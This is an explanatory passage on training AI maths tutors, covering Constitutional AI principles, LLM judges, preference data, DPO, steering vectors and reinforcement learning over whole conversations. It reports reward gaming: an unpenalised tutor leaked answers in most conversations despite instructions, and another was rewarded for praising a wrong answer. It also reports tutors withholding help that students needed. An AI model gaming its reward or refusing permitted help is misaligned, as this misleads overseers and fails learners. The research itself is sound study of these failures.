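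A larger problem is that many of the principles, such as those about integrating technology and making connections across subjects, would suit a curriculum planner, and none covers when a tutor should give an answer or what it should do when a student is wrong. The closest are promises to support self-directed learning "through guided exploration" and to give constructive feedback. For the student with the bracket problem, a judge could use those two to defend either giving the full solution or asking the bracket question.

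One principle commits the tutor to tailoring replies to "individual learning styles". Learning styles are supposed preferences for, say, pictures over speech, and reviews of the research have found little good evidence that matching teaching to them improves learning. The principle therefore conflicts with another on the same list, which commits the tutor to evidence-based practice. In Constitutional AI, a judge applying the learning-styles principle would prefer a reply that offers a diagram only to "visual learners", even though a drawing of a rectangle 3 units high and x+2 units wide can help almost any student see why the 3 in 3(x+2) multiplies both terms.

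### Judges with written criteria

It is hard to find a later study that applied both stages of Constitutional AI to a tutor using principles about teaching, although one may exist. Researchers commonly give an LLM judge written criteria instead, and use its verdicts to test a tutor or choose its training data. Some developers also use a judge's scores directly as rewards.

A written criterion functions much like a principle in the ranking stage. A judge can use "The reply should target the student's main misunderstanding" to assess one reply or to choose between two. If a developer has the judge compare many pairs and trains the tutor on the winners, the process is close to the second half of Constitutional AI.

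Petukhova and colleagues paired good replies with versions that had one quality damaged, which resembles critique and revision in reverse. This avoids relying on a model to improve a bad reply, but the quality of the training depends on how good the original replies are.

Judges with criteria don't replace the full method. A criterion used only for testing changes nothing about the tutor. Even when a judge's verdicts do enter training, the tutor may see only a score or a preferred reply, with no record of why one was better. (As the original Constitutional AI work suggested, this may matter more to people who inspect the training than to the tutor itself.)

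### How to word a principle

Developers also have to decide how specific the principles should be. In 2023, Sandipan Kundu and colleagues compared broad principles about what is good for humanity with specific ones. According to Kyrychenko and colleagues, a few broad principles produced fairly harmless assistants, but specific principles gave finer control over behaviour.

A broad principle for a tutor would be "Choose the response that is best for the student's learning". This covers unforeseen cases, such as a student who asks for help in a second language. But judging responses by it requires knowing what helps the student learn, which remains uncertain. More specific principles, such as "Choose the response that addresses the student's first incorrect step", are easier to check and correct. A sensible constitution might use a broad principle to explain the aim and specific ones for common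 situations.

Kyrychenko and colleagues compared principles that describe what a response should do with principles that describe what it should avoid. They collected 495 items from earlier constitutions, public suggestions and psychology, narrowed them to 185 and turned each into a "Choose the response that" principle. A small language model, Llama-3-8B, then used each principle to choose between paired responses from 1,800 conversations. Its choices matched people's only 57.8% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

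Positively worded principles had 1.27 times the odds of matching a human choice that negatively worded ones had. This is a 27% increase in the odds, not in the probability, though Kyrychenko and colleagues describe it as 27% more likely. A negative principle that matched people's choices 55% of the time would match them about 61% of the time if worded positively. Principles about actions ("provide a reliable response") also did slightly better than those about character ("be a reliable assistant").

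The pattern changed after training. The researchers fine-tuned a version of Llama-3-8B on 11,230 conversations from a harmlessness dataset, using 58 of Anthropic's earlier principles. A separate copy of Llama-3-8B compared the tuned model's responses with the untuned model's, one principle at a time. Eight of the ten principles on which the tuned model did best were worded negatively, and eight of the ten on which it did worst were worded positively.

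A principle about caution with medical advice was among the worst at predicting what people preferred, at 51.3%. Yet after training, the tuned model's responses won 62% of comparisons on that principle. They won only 25% on "Humanity First", a positive and much vaguer principle.

Factors other than the wording may explain the difference. Many of the negative principles named something specific to avoid, while many of the positive ones were abstract, and a small judge may apply abstract principles badly. The training data was about avoiding harm, which may have favoured prohibitions. Across all 58 principles, the tuned model won only 45.5% of comparisons, so on average the judge preferred the untuned model even by the constitution's own standards.

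Kyrychenko and colleagues tested no principles about teaching, so applying these results to a tutor is an inference. "Ask a guiding question" and "do not reveal the answer" both describe specific actions, and the second may be easier for a model to learn. Determining which replies each principle would reward is harder. The table applies four possible principles to the original replies: the full solution (A), the bracket question (B), the praise (C) and the refusal (D).

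| "Choose the response that…" | Replies that fit | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| does not reveal the answer | B, C and D | A refusal does as well as a hint |
| asks a guiding question | B | "Can you check your steps?" also fits |
| asks about the student's own mistake without correcting it | B | A beginner may need to see the method first |
| gives the least help the student needs for the next step | B, if she has met brackets before | The judge has to guess what she can do |

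The prohibition works better as a minimum standard than as a goal. A developer could use it to reject replies that give the answer away when they shouldn't, then rank the rest by whether they help the student with her mistake. With only the positive principle, a model could learn to ask a question and then answer it in the next sentence.

Longer constitutions aren't necessarily better. Kyrychenko and colleagues also trained a model on 15 of the 58 principles, chosen to be stable and to overlap little. It resisted attempts to trick it into unsafe replies more often than the model trained on all 58 (68% against 58%), and the two scored about the same on general knowledge and maths. Developers could probably cut several principles without harm from a list of 25 teaching principles that overlap as much as Puranam's.

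### Who sets the tutor's goal

A principle has to serve someone's purpose, and the people involved with a tutor often want different things. The student wants to finish her homework before class, while her teacher wants her to practise brackets. The school wants every class to follow the same rules, and the company that built the tutor wants students and schools to keep using it.

Anthropic and OpenAI settle most of these conflicts by giving the company that builds the tutor priority over the student. Anthropic calls that company the operator and compares it to a relatively trusted employer. Claude should follow an unusual restriction if it plausibly has a legitimate business reason, even an unstated one. A tutoring company's ban on giving answers would easily meet that standard. Anthropic also gives users some protections that operators can't remove.

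Neither company gives teachers a rank of their own. A teacher can set the tutor's rules only if the company that runs the tutor has built a way to do it. If a student types "My teacher says you can give me the answer", the message has only a student's authority, even if it is true. Anthropic lets operators give chosen users more trust, so a tutoring company could let verified teachers change the rules for their classes.

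Suppose instead that the student pastes in a worksheet marked "No AI help." Under the Model Spec, quoted text has no authority over the model, and Anthropic likewise treats instructions inside a shared document as information. The worksheet therefore doesn't bind the tutor directly, but it is good evidence of what the teacher allows. The tutor should take it into account, much as it would if the student had described the rule herself.

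OpenAI gives developers wide freedom partly because it trusts that those who impose overly restrictive rules will lose customers in an open market. That argument is weaker in schools, where the people who choose the tutor usually aren't the ones who use it. A student can't replace her school's tutor with a better one. She can open another chatbot at home, but that creates pressure to make the school's tutor give answers, whether or not they help her learn.

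Google's LearnLM Team instead avoided committing its models to one definition of good teaching. Teachers or developers describe the behaviour they want, and the model follows the description. This allows for differences between classrooms, but the quality of the teaching depends on whoever writes the description. Students also have no say unless that person gives them one.

A school could instead involve more people in writing the principles. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) points out that designers who choose specific principles build in some of their own preferences, and it describes two alternatives. In Collective Constitutional AI, members of the public propose and vote on guidelines, which researchers turn into principles. In Inverse Constitutional AI, a language model infers principles from choices that people have already made between replies. A school district could invite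 teachers, parents and students to vote, or have a model look for the rules behind experienced teachers' choices.

Either method would make it clearer whose values the tutor reflects, but neither can show that a principle helps students learn. Many teachers believe in learning styles, for instance, so a vote could easily add them to the constitution. It seems better to let people vote on what they want from a tutor, such as how much independence students should have, and to use learning research to decide how to achieve it.

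### An adult who only wants the answer

A carpenter has 15 feet of timber to cut into three equal pieces, each 2 feet longer than the gap it will cover, and he wants to know how wide the gaps can be. His equation is 3(x+2)=15, the same as the student's. A chatbot that replies by asking what the 3 multiplies wastes his time and treats him like a child.

This is the paternalism objection to building teaching principles into a general assistant. People have the right to decide what they want to learn, and most have good reasons not to learn most things. Both companies' documents support giving the carpenter his answer of 3 feet. He has a practical purpose, nothing suggests he wants to study algebra, and he would very likely endorse relying on the chatbot if he thought about it. Teaching principles should therefore apply only when someone has chosen a tutor or there are good signs that they want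 to learn.

A harder case is a 40-year-old woman taking an evening algebra course who tells her tutor that she is tired and just wants the answer to tonight's exercise. One could argue that she made her choice when she enrolled, and that a good tutor should help her keep to it. But she is also an adult who can decide how to spend her evening, and she may know that she will learn more from studying a full solution now than from another half hour of hints.

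The tutor can respect both her goal and her decision. It might say that finding the step herself would be better practice, offer one quick hint, and then give her the full solution if she still wants it. If it kept refusing, it would be putting its idea of her interests above her own, unless the course has a rule she agreed to or the exercise counts towards a grade.

Asking what a person would endorse on reflection also assumes that they know how the help affects them. In the Turkish school trial, students who practised with the unguarded chatbot did worse on the exam but didn't think they had learned less. They might have endorsed their reliance on it because they were wrong about its effects. A tutor therefore has reason to warn an adult, before giving the answer, that they are likely to learn less by relying on it. If the student is 14, her teacher also has reason to set limits that she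 can't switch off, provided that the teacher can loosen them when she is stuck.

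## Human and AI preferences: whose judgement of good teaching is learned

A developer who trains a tutor on comparisons between replies has to decide who makes the comparisons. A student with homework due in ten minutes will probably choose the full solution to 3(x+2)=15 (reply A) over the bracket question (reply B). Her teacher may choose B because the class has a quiz tomorrow. Both choices can enter the training data without any record of who chose or why.

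### What a preference label means

The table shows what a vote for the bracket question might mean, depending on who casts it.

| Rater | What the vote might mean | What the rater can't easily tell |
|---|---|---|
| Student | "I'd like to work it out", or just "this one is shorter" | Whether she will remember it tomorrow |
| Teacher | "It goes to the mistake I see every year" | Whether this student would give up |
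| Paid annotator | "It fits my instructions better" | Whether the instructions describe good teaching |
| Language model | It fits the written criteria, as the model reads them | Whether a real student would understand it |

Students know best whether a reply confused them, but they are poor judges of how much they are learning. In a 2019 experiment at Harvard, Louis Deslauriers and colleagues found that physics students learned more in classes where they worked on problems than in lectures, yet felt that they had learned less. In the Turkish school trial, students likewise didn't notice that they had learned less with the unguarded chatbot. A tutor trained on students' votes could therefore learn to avoid the replies that teach them most.

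Students' votes also reflect how much they like the tutor. *LearnLM* reports that in Google's tests of the model, experts playing students were more willing to reuse a tutor they found warm and competent. Warmth may keep a student working, but a warm reply can also praise a wrong answer, as reply C does.

### Experts as students and as reviewers

Google asked the raters who supplied LearnLM's training preferences to label the model's replies by how well they followed the instruction that opened each conversation, rather than to decide what good teaching is. Some instructions were firm rules, such as not revealing the answer, while others concerned tone. A vote for the bracket question would then mean that it followed the instruction. If the instruction had been to show a full worked solution, the same rater should have voted for A.

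To test the result, the team had experienced tutors play students in 49 scenarios, each time talking to LearnLM and to one rival model. Other experts then read the transcripts and said which model had taught better. They made 10,192 assessments of 2,360 conversations.

Google added some of LearnLM's improvements to Gemini 2.0 in December 2024, and by May 2025 the team had built LearnLM's teaching abilities into Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash. That month the team ran a larger comparison, described in *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* (2025). In it, 189 educators played students in 1,333 blind match-ups between five models, and 206 reviewers judged the transcripts.

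| Comparison | Experts playing the student | Experts reading the transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| LearnLM and GPT-4o | Preferred LearnLM | Preferred LearnLM (+31%) |
| LearnLM and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No substantial preference | Preferred LearnLM (+11%) |
| LearnLM and Gemini 1.5 Pro | No substantial preference | Preferred LearnLM (+13%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT-4o | Ranked them equally for reaching the learning goal | Preferred Gemini 2.5 Pro |

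(The percentages measure how strongly reviewers leaned towards LearnLM on a seven-point scale, so +31% doesn't mean that it won 31% more often.)

The comparison with Gemini 1.5 Pro is the most informative about training, because Google made LearnLM from that model by adding teaching data. Reviewers noticed the difference, but people in the student role had no clear preference. The 2025 results can't isolate the effect of the teaching data, because Gemini 2.5 Pro differs from its rivals in many other ways.

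Google's explanation for the split is that what students find helpful at the time often differs from good teaching. One educator thought a lazy student would love ChatGPT-4o, but that it was a poor tutor. Some reasons role-players gave in 2024 fit this explanation. Of 94 sampled explanations from people who preferred LearnLM, 32 mentioned whether a tutor gave away answers, compared with 15 of 80 from people who preferred the rival. But one participant thought LearnLM had held back answers from a student who clearly needed them.

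The reviewers' task may also have shaped their choices. In 2025 they filled in Google's own 25-item teaching rubric, organised around the five LearnLM principles, before saying which tutor they preferred. Their preference may partly reflect agreement with Google about what matters in teaching. The people playing students were educators too, and a real 14-year-old might like being given the answer even more than they did.

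Neither study measured learning, so they can't show whether the reviewers or the role-players were better judges of it. In the 2025 study's test of spotting mistakes in maths, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether each tutor, including itself, had responded correctly. It came first with 87.4%, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 85.8%.

### How DPO learns from a pair

DPO needs no separate reward model, because the tutor's own probabilities can play that part. As in the sycophancy calculation, RLHF in theory multiplies the starting probability of each reply by e^(r/β), up to a constant. Turning that equation round gives the reward that would explain any change in probability:

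$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

Here x is the conversation so far, π_θ is the model in training and π_ref is a frozen copy of the model it started from. The term c(x) is the same for every reply to the same conversation, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. Putting the difference into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss for a preferred reply y_w and a rejected reply y_l:

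$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Suppose a teacher prefers the bracket question (B) to the full solution (A), and β is 0.1. Before training, both ratios are 1, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training makes B four times as likely as it was and A half as likely, the value inside the large brackets is 0.1 × (1.39 + 0.69), or 0.21, and the loss falls to 0.59.

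The lower β is, the further the model has to move from where it started to match the teacher's preference. The model predicts her choice with 73% confidence when the value in the brackets reaches 1. For that to happen, the odds of B over A have to rise about 7-fold if β is 0.5, and about 22,000-fold if β is 0.1.

The loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two replies change relative to each other, so it also falls, to 0.62, if B becomes half as likely and A a tenth as likely. The model must then be writing other replies more often, and this pair gives no information about whether those replies are good.

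### Preferences without a person

Good comparisons from teachers are expensive, and Petukhova and colleagues describe synthetic preferences as the more scalable choice. *Pedagogical Alignment of Large Language Models* (Sonkar, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2024) used no human raters. GPT-4 played both the tutor and a student with a biology question. Before each reply, the tutor labelled the student's last answer, chose an action and recorded progress on the current sub-problem. The actions included pointing out a mistake with a hint, and giving the solution after several failed attempts.

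The researchers fine-tuned three small open models on 600 of these conversations. To build the preference data, they had each small tutor and GPT-4 reply to the same student. If any of the two replies' three labels differed, they counted GPT-4's reply as better. The "preference" is therefore an assumption that GPT-4 teaches better than a small model trained to imitate it. If GPT-4 misjudged a student's answer and the small model judged it correctly, the researchers would still have counted GPT-4's reply as better.

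On 450 test conversations, DPO raised the share of labels that matched GPT-4's from 64% to 77% for Llama, from 65% to 74% for Mistral and from 23% to 73% for Zephyr. DPO also helped in longer conversations. The fine-tuned Llama fell from 75% to 60% by the eighth exchange, while the preference-trained versions stayed at about 75%.

A model that matches GPT-4's labels may still give answers away, so Sonkar and colleagues also compared the model's perplexity on a hint with its perplexity on a solution given too early. Lower perplexity means the model is more likely to write that reply. The table lists the hint's perplexity first and the solution's second.

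| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 2.02 / 2.04 | 1.77 / 2.44 | 1.70 / 2.45 |
| Mistral | 2.11 / 2.06 | 2.06 / 5.51 | 1.86 / 5.49 |
| Zephyr | 2.05 / 2.09 | 2.09 / 13.9 | 1.91 / 16.44 |

Sonkar and colleagues conclude that learning from preferences greatly strengthens the tendency to guide, but in their figures most of the improvement comes from ordinary fine-tuning. For Llama and Mistral, DPO made hints slightly more likely and barely changed the likelihood of solutions. The comparison is also uneven, because the preference-trained models were trained on data from another 600 conversations. Fine-tuning on all 1,200 might have closed some of the gap.

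### Rewarding the student's next answer

A rater who prefers the bracket question is guessing that it will help. Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, tried to put that guess into the preference data directly. They used MathDial, a set of tutoring dialogues about maths word problems in which crowdworkers play the tutor and GPT-3.5 plays the student. At each point they collected replies from the human tutor, GPT-4o and two small Llama models, and gave each reply a score:

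$$s = \lambda y + (1-\lambda) r$$

A separate model trained on tutoring dialogues predicts y, the chance that the student's next answer will be correct. GPT-4o rates the teaching from 1 to 10, and r is that rating rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The rating criteria include accuracy, finding the error, hinting, encouragement and withholding the final answer. The weight λ sets the balance between y and r. Two replies form a preference pair only if their scores differ by more than 0.1.

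The choice of λ can reverse a preference. Suppose the bracket question has a 50% chance of a correct answer and a teaching rating of 0.9. "The 3 multiplies both terms, so what is 3 times 2?" has a 95% chance but a rating of only 0.5, because it gives away the key step. (These numbers are invented.)

| λ | Bracket question | "What is 3 times 2?" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.61 | Prefer the bracket question |
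| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.73 | Too close, so no pair |
| 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.84 | Prefer "What is 3 times 2?" |

The researchers obtained 9,662 training pairs with λ set to 0.5. They first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 of GPT-4o's replies and then applied DPO. They used a β of 0.1 because the model had to change a lot to improve the predicted answers.

| Tutor | Predicted chance of a correct next answer | GPT-4o's rating (out of 10) |
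|---|---|---|
| Human tutors in MathDial | 45% | 6.97 |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 9.40 |
| Llama, fine-tuned on GPT-4o's replies | 47% | 8.93 |
| The same model after DPO | 65% | 9.37 |

The 65% is a prediction from the same model that helped choose the training pairs. As in Bai and colleagues' experiment with two reward models, the tutor may have learned to exploit that model's quirks. A second predictor, trained on different dialogues, would have been a useful check.

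One of the paper's examples suggests how the tutor raised its score. A student is working out the profit on strawberries bought at $50 a dozen and sold at $30 per half dozen. The DPO tutor tells her to find the cost of half a dozen first and asks for $50 divided by 2. Her predicted chance of answering correctly is 84%, compared with 59% after GPT-4o's reply, and GPT-4o rates the teaching 10 out of 10. But the tutor has chosen the step and the operation, so she only has to divide. Scarlatos and colleagues say that most of the tutor's questions require more than this, and that it learned to break problems into manageable tasks. They may be right on both points, but a reward for the next correct answer doesn't distinguish a well-chosen small step from one that is too easy.

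Two university students also compared the tutors at 50 points in ten dialogues, without knowing which tutor had written which reply. On average they ranked the DPO tutor above GPT-4o and the human tutors, and gave it the highest teaching score. But they barely agreed with each other. When they ranked replies by how likely each was to lead to a correct answer, their Kendall's tau was 0.06, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Ignoring ties, they put two replies in the same order about 53% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

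The two volunteers' teaching scores had a correlation of only 0.15. GPT-4o's scores had an average correlation of 0.27 with theirs, but this could reflect shared tastes rather than knowledge of what helps a student learn. In Zhang and colleagues' work, even experienced teachers often disagreed about whether a pupil was ready for more challenge. If a developer averages such labels, the reward model learns a compromise that may not match any rater's idea of good teaching.

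### Effects several turns later

Scarlatos and colleagues' predictor predicts only one turn ahead, which may be too soon to judge a tutor's reply to the bracket problem. If the tutor gives the full solution, the student can reply "x=3", which is correct. If the tutor asks what the 3 multiplies, she might say "the x", which is incomplete. A label based on her next message would rate the full solution higher.

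Two turns later, though, she may have corrected her first line herself, which prepares her better for the quiz than copying x=3. A rater who sees only the first reply has to imagine all of this, including how the tutor would respond to "the x", because a good opening question helps little if the tutor then gives the answer.

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Multi-turn Student Outcomes with LLM Tutors* proposes choosing the tutor's next move by its long-term effect. The method first reduces the conversation to a short description of the student's state. A policy (a rule for choosing actions) then picks a broad teaching action for that state.

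For the bracket problem, the states might be "has never expanded a bracket", "knows the method but slipped" and "can do it alone". The actions might be showing an example, asking a question, giving the answer or setting a harder problem. That makes 12 combinations of state and action, far fewer than the sentences a tutor could write, so training needs much less computing power. The policy can learn that giving the answer solves the current problem but tends to leave the student in the same state.

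In simulations with a language model as the student, this approach improved students' long-term outcomes by 50% over tutors that relied on prompts. Human judgement still matters, because developers define the states and actions. If no state distinguishes a student who is about to give up from one who is merely slow, the policy will respond to both in the same way.

### Steering a tutor without retraining it

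Fine-tuning and DPO usually build one balance of preferences into a model's weights, but two teachers may want different tutors. A steering vector lets them share the same model. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, h, that represents the text so far. Steering adds another list, v, to it:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The weights stay frozen, and α sets how strongly v changes the reply. Developers can learn v from preference pairs using almost the same loss as DPO, with the steered model in place of π_θ and the unsteered one in place of π_ref.

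Lee, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026), in *Letting Tutor Personas Speak Up for LLMs*, used this method to imitate the styles of 21 real maths tutors. They fine-tuned a model on all the tutors' dialogues to get an "average" tutor. In each pair, the preferred reply was what a particular tutor had written, and the rejected reply was the average tutor's version. All the tutors shared one vector, and each had a coefficient that made its effect stronger or weaker.

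In the middle of dialogues, where most of the teaching happens, an LLM judge found the steered replies closer to the real tutor's style 58.7% of the time. It is less clear that the method captured each tutor's individual style. Lee and colleagues' figures imply that the coefficients typically differed from their average by only about 10%, so the replies were steered by nearly the same amount for every tutor. Much of the gain may come from making the replies less generic.

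These pairs also don't reflect any judgement of quality, because the preferred reply is always the one the tutor wrote. One tutor in the data gave a muddled explanation of why a fraction was "a weird one". When the researchers steered the model towards that tutor, it replied "Yes" with a thumbs-up when a student had just made a mistake.

Fawzi, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PIVOT*, learned a separate vector for each of seven teaching moves. For the bracket problem, the moves might look like this:

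| Move | Example |
|---|---|
| Feedback | "Your first line isn't right yet." |
| Pump | "Tell me more." |
| Focusing | "Why did you write 3x+2?" |
| Hint | "What does the 3 multiply?" |
| Prompt | "So 3 times 2 is?" |
| Assertion | "The first line should be 3x+6=15." |
| Metacognition | "How sure are you about that line?" |

To learn the vector for hints, the researchers have a frozen 9-billion-parameter Qwen model write replies and an LLM judge label the move in each one. Replies that give real hints become the preferred ones, and replies that make other moves become the rejected ones. The researchers then update the vector and repeat the process. The judge only has to identify the move in a reply, which people find much easier than deciding which reply is better. Two people who labelled 160 replies agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa above 0.88, although they also used their disagreements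 to refine the rubric.

With the strength α set to 1.5, the model made the requested move 89% of the time on held-out maths dialogues and 81% of the time on conversations from a university AI course not used in training. About a quarter of the replies in each set failed a relevance check. When α was above 2, relevance and fluency dropped sharply.

The teacher then chooses the move. Fawzi and colleagues gave 30 maths teachers sliders for six of the moves and had them steer conversations with a simulated student. Teachers used hints throughout, asked for reasoning more often when students were stuck, and relied more on direct explanation when students were passive or unsure. Afterwards, 22 preferred their steered conversation to one with the sliders at zero, 3 preferred the unsteered version and 5 had no preference. The test favoured steering because teachers could adjust the sliders and regenerate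 the steered conversation until they were satisfied, but could not regenerate the unsteered one.

The sliders also don't adjust automatically as a student learns. If a teacher turns up direct explanation for a student who has never expanded a bracket, the teacher has to turn it down once the student can do it, or the tutor will keep explaining.

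## Reinforcement learning over whole tutoring conversations

With sliders, a teacher decides when a student no longer needs direct explanation. A tutor that makes this decision alone has to learn how its replies affect the rest of the conversation, which it can't learn from comparisons between two single replies. Researchers have therefore begun to let a tutor hold whole conversations, score each one at the end and train the tutor to produce more like those that score well. This takes thousands of conversations, many of them bad, so a language model plays the student.

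### How the training works

In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, as a tutor. Another small model, Llama 3.1 8B, played the student. The researchers picked 10,000 maths problems that Llama could solve sometimes but not reliably. On average it solved 25% of them alone.

Training on one problem goes like this:

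1. The tutor and the student discuss the problem for up to 16 turns. For about half of the problems the student opens with an attempt, and for the others the tutor opens.
2. The student writes eight complete solutions with the conversation still in view. The share that are correct is r_sol.
3. An LLM judge reads the conversation. One prompt asks whether the tutor gave away the solution, and another asks whether it kept its messages short and let the student do most of the talking. The judge answers each prompt twice. If all four verdicts are favourable, r_ped is 1, and otherwise it is 0.
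4. A formula turns r_sol and r_ped into one reward for the whole conversation.
5. The tutor and the student do all this eight times for the same problem, and training makes the better conversations more likely.

The last step uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for mathematical reasoning. Proximal policy optimisation, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, usually needs an extra model to estimate how good a result to expect. GRPO uses the group's average instead. If r_i is the reward for conversation i, its advantage is

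$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}$$

A positive advantage makes everything the tutor wrote in that conversation more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. The update excludes the student's words because the student model never changes. All eight conversations are about the same problem, so the tutor isn't penalized when the problem is hard. If all eight get the same reward, the tutor learns nothing from them.

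GRPO gives every turn in a conversation the same credit. If the tutor asks what the 3 in 3(x+2)=15 multiplies and then gives away x=3 a few turns later, training discourages the good question as well as giving away the answer. This problem should shrink over many conversations if good questions lead to good endings more often than bad ones do. Developers can score each turn instead, but Adak and colleagues point out that per-turn rewards are easier to game, while rewards at the end are closer to real learning but noisier.

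One run covered about 2,000 problems, or 16,000 conversations, and cost around $400 in computing. Nobody had to label anything.

### The price of a leaked answer

The reward for a conversation in Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' main design is

$$r = r_{\text{sol}} + (r_{\text{ped}} - 1)\lambda$$

If the judge approves, the second term is zero and the reward is the student's solve rate. If the judge objects, the reward falls by λ.

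Suppose the tutor gives away the answer to 3(x+2)=15 in four of the eight conversations. The student then gets 90% of its solutions right, but the judge objects, so r_sol is 0.9 and r_ped is 0. In the other four the tutor guides the student, who gets 50% right, and the judge approves. (The numbers are invented.)

| λ | Reward for leaking | Reward for guiding | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
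| 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | Leaking |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Neither |
| 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.5 | Guiding |

Guiding earns a higher reward than telling once λ exceeds 0.4, the difference between their solve rates. Because GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, guiding gets the same advantage here whether λ is 0.41 or 0.75. Other problems need a larger λ. If telling the student the answer raised the solve rate from 0.1 to 0.9, guiding would earn the higher reward only with λ above 0.8. Once λ is above 1, any conversation that the judge approves earns a higher reward than any that it rejects.

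The researchers tested their tutors on 500 new problems, with a judge from a different model family. The table shows how many percentage points the student's solve rate rose after the conversation, and how often the tutor leaked the solution.

| Tutor | Rise in solve rate (points) | Conversations with a leak (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 11.3 | 29.3 |
| Trained with λ=0 | 36.2 | 89.5 |
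| Trained with λ=0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1 |
| Trained with λ=0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6 |
| Trained with λ=1 | 24.7 | 18.4 |
| Trained with λ=1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1 |
| Trained with λ=1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4 |
| Fine-tuned on approved conversations | 8.9 | 36.0 |
| Multi-turn version of DPO | 16.4 | 35.6 |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash | 4.3 | 0.9 |
| GPT-4o | 33.1 | 35.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.7 | 61.0 |
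| DeepSeek V3 | 39.3 | 46.6 |

With no penalty, the tutor learned to give answers away in nine out of ten conversations, despite a prompt instruction never to reveal them. Qwen2.5-7B can solve about 66% of these problems itself, so a student who started at 25% and copied every answer would gain about 41 points, close to the observed gain of 36.2 points.

A penalty of λ=0.75 cut leaks to 10.6% and kept about two-thirds of the gain. But the results don't change steadily as λ rises. The tutor trained with λ=1 leaked more than the one with λ=0.75, and the one with λ=1.25 did better than the λ=1 tutor on both measures. Some of these differences are probably chance variation between training runs.

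The large general models raised the solve rate the most but often leaked the solution. LearnLM leaked less often but raised the solve rate less, and Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues suggest that it may be too reluctant to help students who need more direct guidance. LearnLM is also at a disadvantage on solve rate because the student takes the test with the tutor's messages in view. A tutor that writes down more of the method will score higher even if the student did less of the thinking.

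Reinforcement learning did little damage to the tutor's general abilities. The researchers tested a stricter version, in which any objection from the judge replaced the whole reward with −1, and it lost less than two points on each of three standard tests, one of general knowledge and two of maths. Fine-tuning on approved conversations cut the two maths scores from 86.8% to 79.5% and from 75.4% to 66.0%, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because fine-tuning used a learning rate 40 times as high as reinforcement learning did. Multi-turn DPO lost nothing on any of the three tests, but it didn't reduce leaks.

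One of the paper's examples shows a gap in the reward. In the problem, someone means to square the number on a calculator's display but presses the square root key by mistake and gets 9, and the student must find the intended result. The number was 81, so the right answer is 81², or 6,561. The tutor trained with λ=0.75 leads its student to 81, stops there and congratulates it on working out the answer alone. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues present this as an example of good guidance. The judge's two prompts covered leaks and style, but not whether the tutor was right. Such errors do lower the reward through the solve rate, but when λ is above 1, a polite conversation that ends in a wrong answer still earns a higher reward than one that gives away the right answer.

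### Eight goals at once

In *PEARL*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced the judge's single yes-or-no verdict with scores for eight qualities, including accuracy, and built a more elaborate simulated student.

Before a conversation starts, a language model lists the pieces of knowledge that a problem requires, and a fixed set of rules determines which ones depend on others. For the bracket problem, the list might be "multiply out a bracket" and "isolate x". The simulator marks each piece as mastered or not and sets how active, persistent, quick to understand, articulate and attentive the student is. At each turn, it chooses a behaviour, such as making an attempt, asking for help or going off topic, then writes the student's message. After the tutor replies, the simulator updates what the student has mastered. Researchers can therefore vary the student's knowledge and traits separately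 while keeping the same tutor, for example by simulating an attentive student who can't expand brackets.

Adding the eight scores together gives more influence to those that vary more. Suppose four of the eight conversations score 0.9 for not leaking and 0.5 for encouraging reflection, while the other four score 0.1 and 0.7. The totals are 1.4 and 0.8, so training favors the first group because the scores for not leaking differ more. Chang and colleagues instead calculate a separate advantage for each quality and then average them. The first group gets +1 for not leaking and −1 for reflection, the second gets the reverse, and both averages are zero.

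Separate normalisation therefore stops one quality from dominating the others. It can also let a modest difference in reflection cancel a serious difference in leaks, as it does here, which a school might not want. Chang and colleagues' method allows different weights, but they used equal ones. They made an exception for conversations that stop before the teaching is finished, which score zero on everything.

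They started from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, fine-tuned it on conversations with DeepSeek V3.2 as the tutor, and then applied reinforcement learning. The table shows scores out of 100 from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was not used in the training.

| Quality | What the judge looks for | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct explanations, calculations and feedback | 85.7 | 88.6 |
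| Leakage control | No answer or decisive step before the student has had a chance | 41.1 | 76.5 |
| Completeness | All necessary steps covered and mistakes dealt with | 92.2 | 94.7 |
| Cognitive load | Short, clear messages with nothing irrelevant | 72.3 | 86.9 |
| Socratic guidance | Questions that leave the student as the main problem solver | 73.1 | 77.3 |
| Metacognition | Prompts to explain, check and reflect | 37.0 | 82.6 |
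| Adaptivity | A change of approach when the student is stuck | 60.9 | 73.5 |
| Emotional support | Encouragement, with mistakes treated as normal | 90.7 | 93.3 |
| Average | | 69.1 | 84.2 |

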